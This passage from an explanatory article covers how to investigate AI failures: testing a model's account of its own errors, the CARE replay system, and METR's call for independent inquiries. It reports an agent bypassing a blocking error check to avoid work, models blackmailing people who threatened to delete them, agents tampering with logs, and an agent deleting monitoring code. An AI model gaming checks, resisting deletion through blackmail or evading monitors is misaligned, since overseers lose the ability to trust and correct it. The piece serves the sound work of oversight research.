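The third study reversed the result. It used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, answered by ChatGPT-5. People who read the model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. This time the overall differences were clearly significant (p < .001). The group with explanations also got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the AI's 60%.

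The reversal probably happened because readers could check the law-school explanations against the text of the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. If so, the effect of a diagnosis depends on what it claims. A reader can check a claim about a misprinted heading but not one about panic or confusion, which may only add to the reader's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, comments from people who judged factual claims with AI help fit this explanation. One said that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic", while another found explanations of the AI's uncertainty "very contradictory and confused".

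Even in the most successful group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. An overseer can reduce the risk by examining the records and writing down the likely causes before reading the model's account.

### Turning an account into a test

A defensible procedure uses the account to decide what to test:

1. Preserve the records before questioning the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI incidents, gives the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. The overseer should also save the model version and settings, and store everything where the agent can't change it. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs.
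2. Collect the account. Start with an open question, and mention particular suspects only afterwards. Ask each version of the question in a separate copy of the saved session, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.
3. Turn the account into a prediction that rival explanations don't share, and write it down before running anything.
4. Run the intervention many times, along with a control that changes something harmless.
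5. Give a verdict, which can be "supported", "contradicted", "several causes" or "unknown".

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies much of this to Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi had to add an automatic error check to a code library and then submit its work, but the check blocked the submission because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

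Kimi broke the rule less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators then tested whether Kimi was hiding something by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look. A narrow review would miss the workaround, so if Kimi was covering up, it should have chosen one more often after breaking the rule than after fixing all the errors. They saw no such pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that Kimi was knowingly acting against the developer, and warned that the last test might have missed such behavior. Fewer errors would also have reduced workarounds if Kimi had doubted its ability to fix them all, so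 the first result alone doesn't show that it was avoiding work.

In another test described in the post, models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail. But removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. An overseer who relied on the most striking sentences in the reasoning would have chosen the wrong cause.

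### Controlled replay in a working business

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this procedure at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. A model with 31 billion weights handles customers' complaints, and its failures become training material for the next version. The system first has to establish whether the model was responsible for each failure.

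CARE uses a stronger outside model to inspect the conversations and never asks the failing model for its own account. Jiang and colleagues expect that a model would reinforce its errors if it diagnosed its own failures. The inspecting model doesn't see which version produced a conversation or how anyone has rated it. A separate reviewer then challenges each finding, and the system records a case as inconclusive if the evidence doesn't settle it.

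For a confirmed failure, the possible causes are the model, its written policy or prompt, a tool or the surrounding software, the inspector, and a technical fault such as a timeout. Where feasible, the system replays the case while changing the model, the policy and the tools separately. In one example, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. Three replays could help to explain this:

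- another model with the same policy and tool result
- the same model with a policy that forbids unsupported claims about an order
- the same model with a tool that also reports whether the food is ready.

If all three changes remove the error, replay has found three possible repairs without showing which part was at fault. CARE therefore has a label for several causes and another for "unknown". It also looks for the first thing that went wrong. If a tool failed before the model made its mistake, engineers repair the tool, and the case isn't used to train the model. Before training on any other failure, the system reruns the model at the point of the mistake to see whether the error recurs.

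Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which had previously done the job. This suggests the whole process works, but it doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, since training on good replies could help even if some cases were mislabeled. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate their attributions were, and they acknowledge that any errors carry over into training.

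A verdict of "unknown" is useful because a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair. If a company blames the model for an error caused by a faulty tool, it may train the model to work around the fault, and the workaround can cause new errors once somebody fixes the tool. Anthropic gave a verdict of this kind on the training behind Mythos 5's biased reasoning, reporting that it "could not identify a single root cause". This was safer than its earlier claim about what the models had believed, since withdrawn.

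### Who should run the investigation

The developer has the best access to the evidence but also an interest in what an investigation concludes. In July 2026, METR published the proposal "How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have outside researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

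The proposed investigations would examine what the agent did and how its reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have the developer remove parts of the training data to test their effect. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

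The first outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack (METR, 2026) concentrated on one week of the agents' behaviour. It excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe how the agents reasoned and worked together, but the training that led to the behaviour was largely outside their remit.

### When nobody can rerun the failure

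Often nobody can replay the failure. The agent may have used live websites that have since changed, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. A chatbot user who can't see the developer's instructions to the model may have no practical way to rerun an answer. Even when replay is possible, the number of runs needed rises quickly. Zhou and colleagues' method needs eight further runs per answer to test two suspect pieces of text, and more if the pieces matter only in combination.

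An AI's account of its failure can suggest causes that an investigator would have missed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received fake defamatory material about Anthropic and then invented search results. This looked like deception, but closer examination suggested that the model had taken the material for an attack on its instructions, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. Few people would think of that explanation without reading what the model wrote.

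An account can also reduce the number of tests needed by suggesting which cause to test first, even if it is often wrong. Suppose a failure has ten equally likely causes and an investigator tests them one at a time. Finding the true cause takes 5.5 tests on average. If the model names the right cause 40% of the time and the investigator starts with its suggestion, the average falls to 4. If the model is only guessing, the average stays at 5.5, and if it always names a wrong cause, the average rises to 6. The possible loss is small because the investigator still tests the suggestion. It becomes much larger if the investigator accepts the account without testing it, or leaves the true cause off the list because of it.

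An overseer who hasn't tested an account has to consider what happens if it is false. Correcting a heading that a model blames for its mistake does little harm, even if the heading wasn't the cause. But restoring an agent's access to payments because it says it misread a policy could be expensive. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may treat a model's statement that it relied on nothing as proof that it didn't, and they recommend using such statements only to supplement reruns in high-stakes settings.

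The effectiveness of some safeguards also depends on why the failure happened. If an agent deleted monitoring code because it was confused, a filter that asks for approval before destructive commands may be enough. If it deleted the code deliberately, it may find a way around the filter. Until the cause is known, the safer choice is a restriction that works in both cases, such as running the agent under an account without permission to change the monitoring code.
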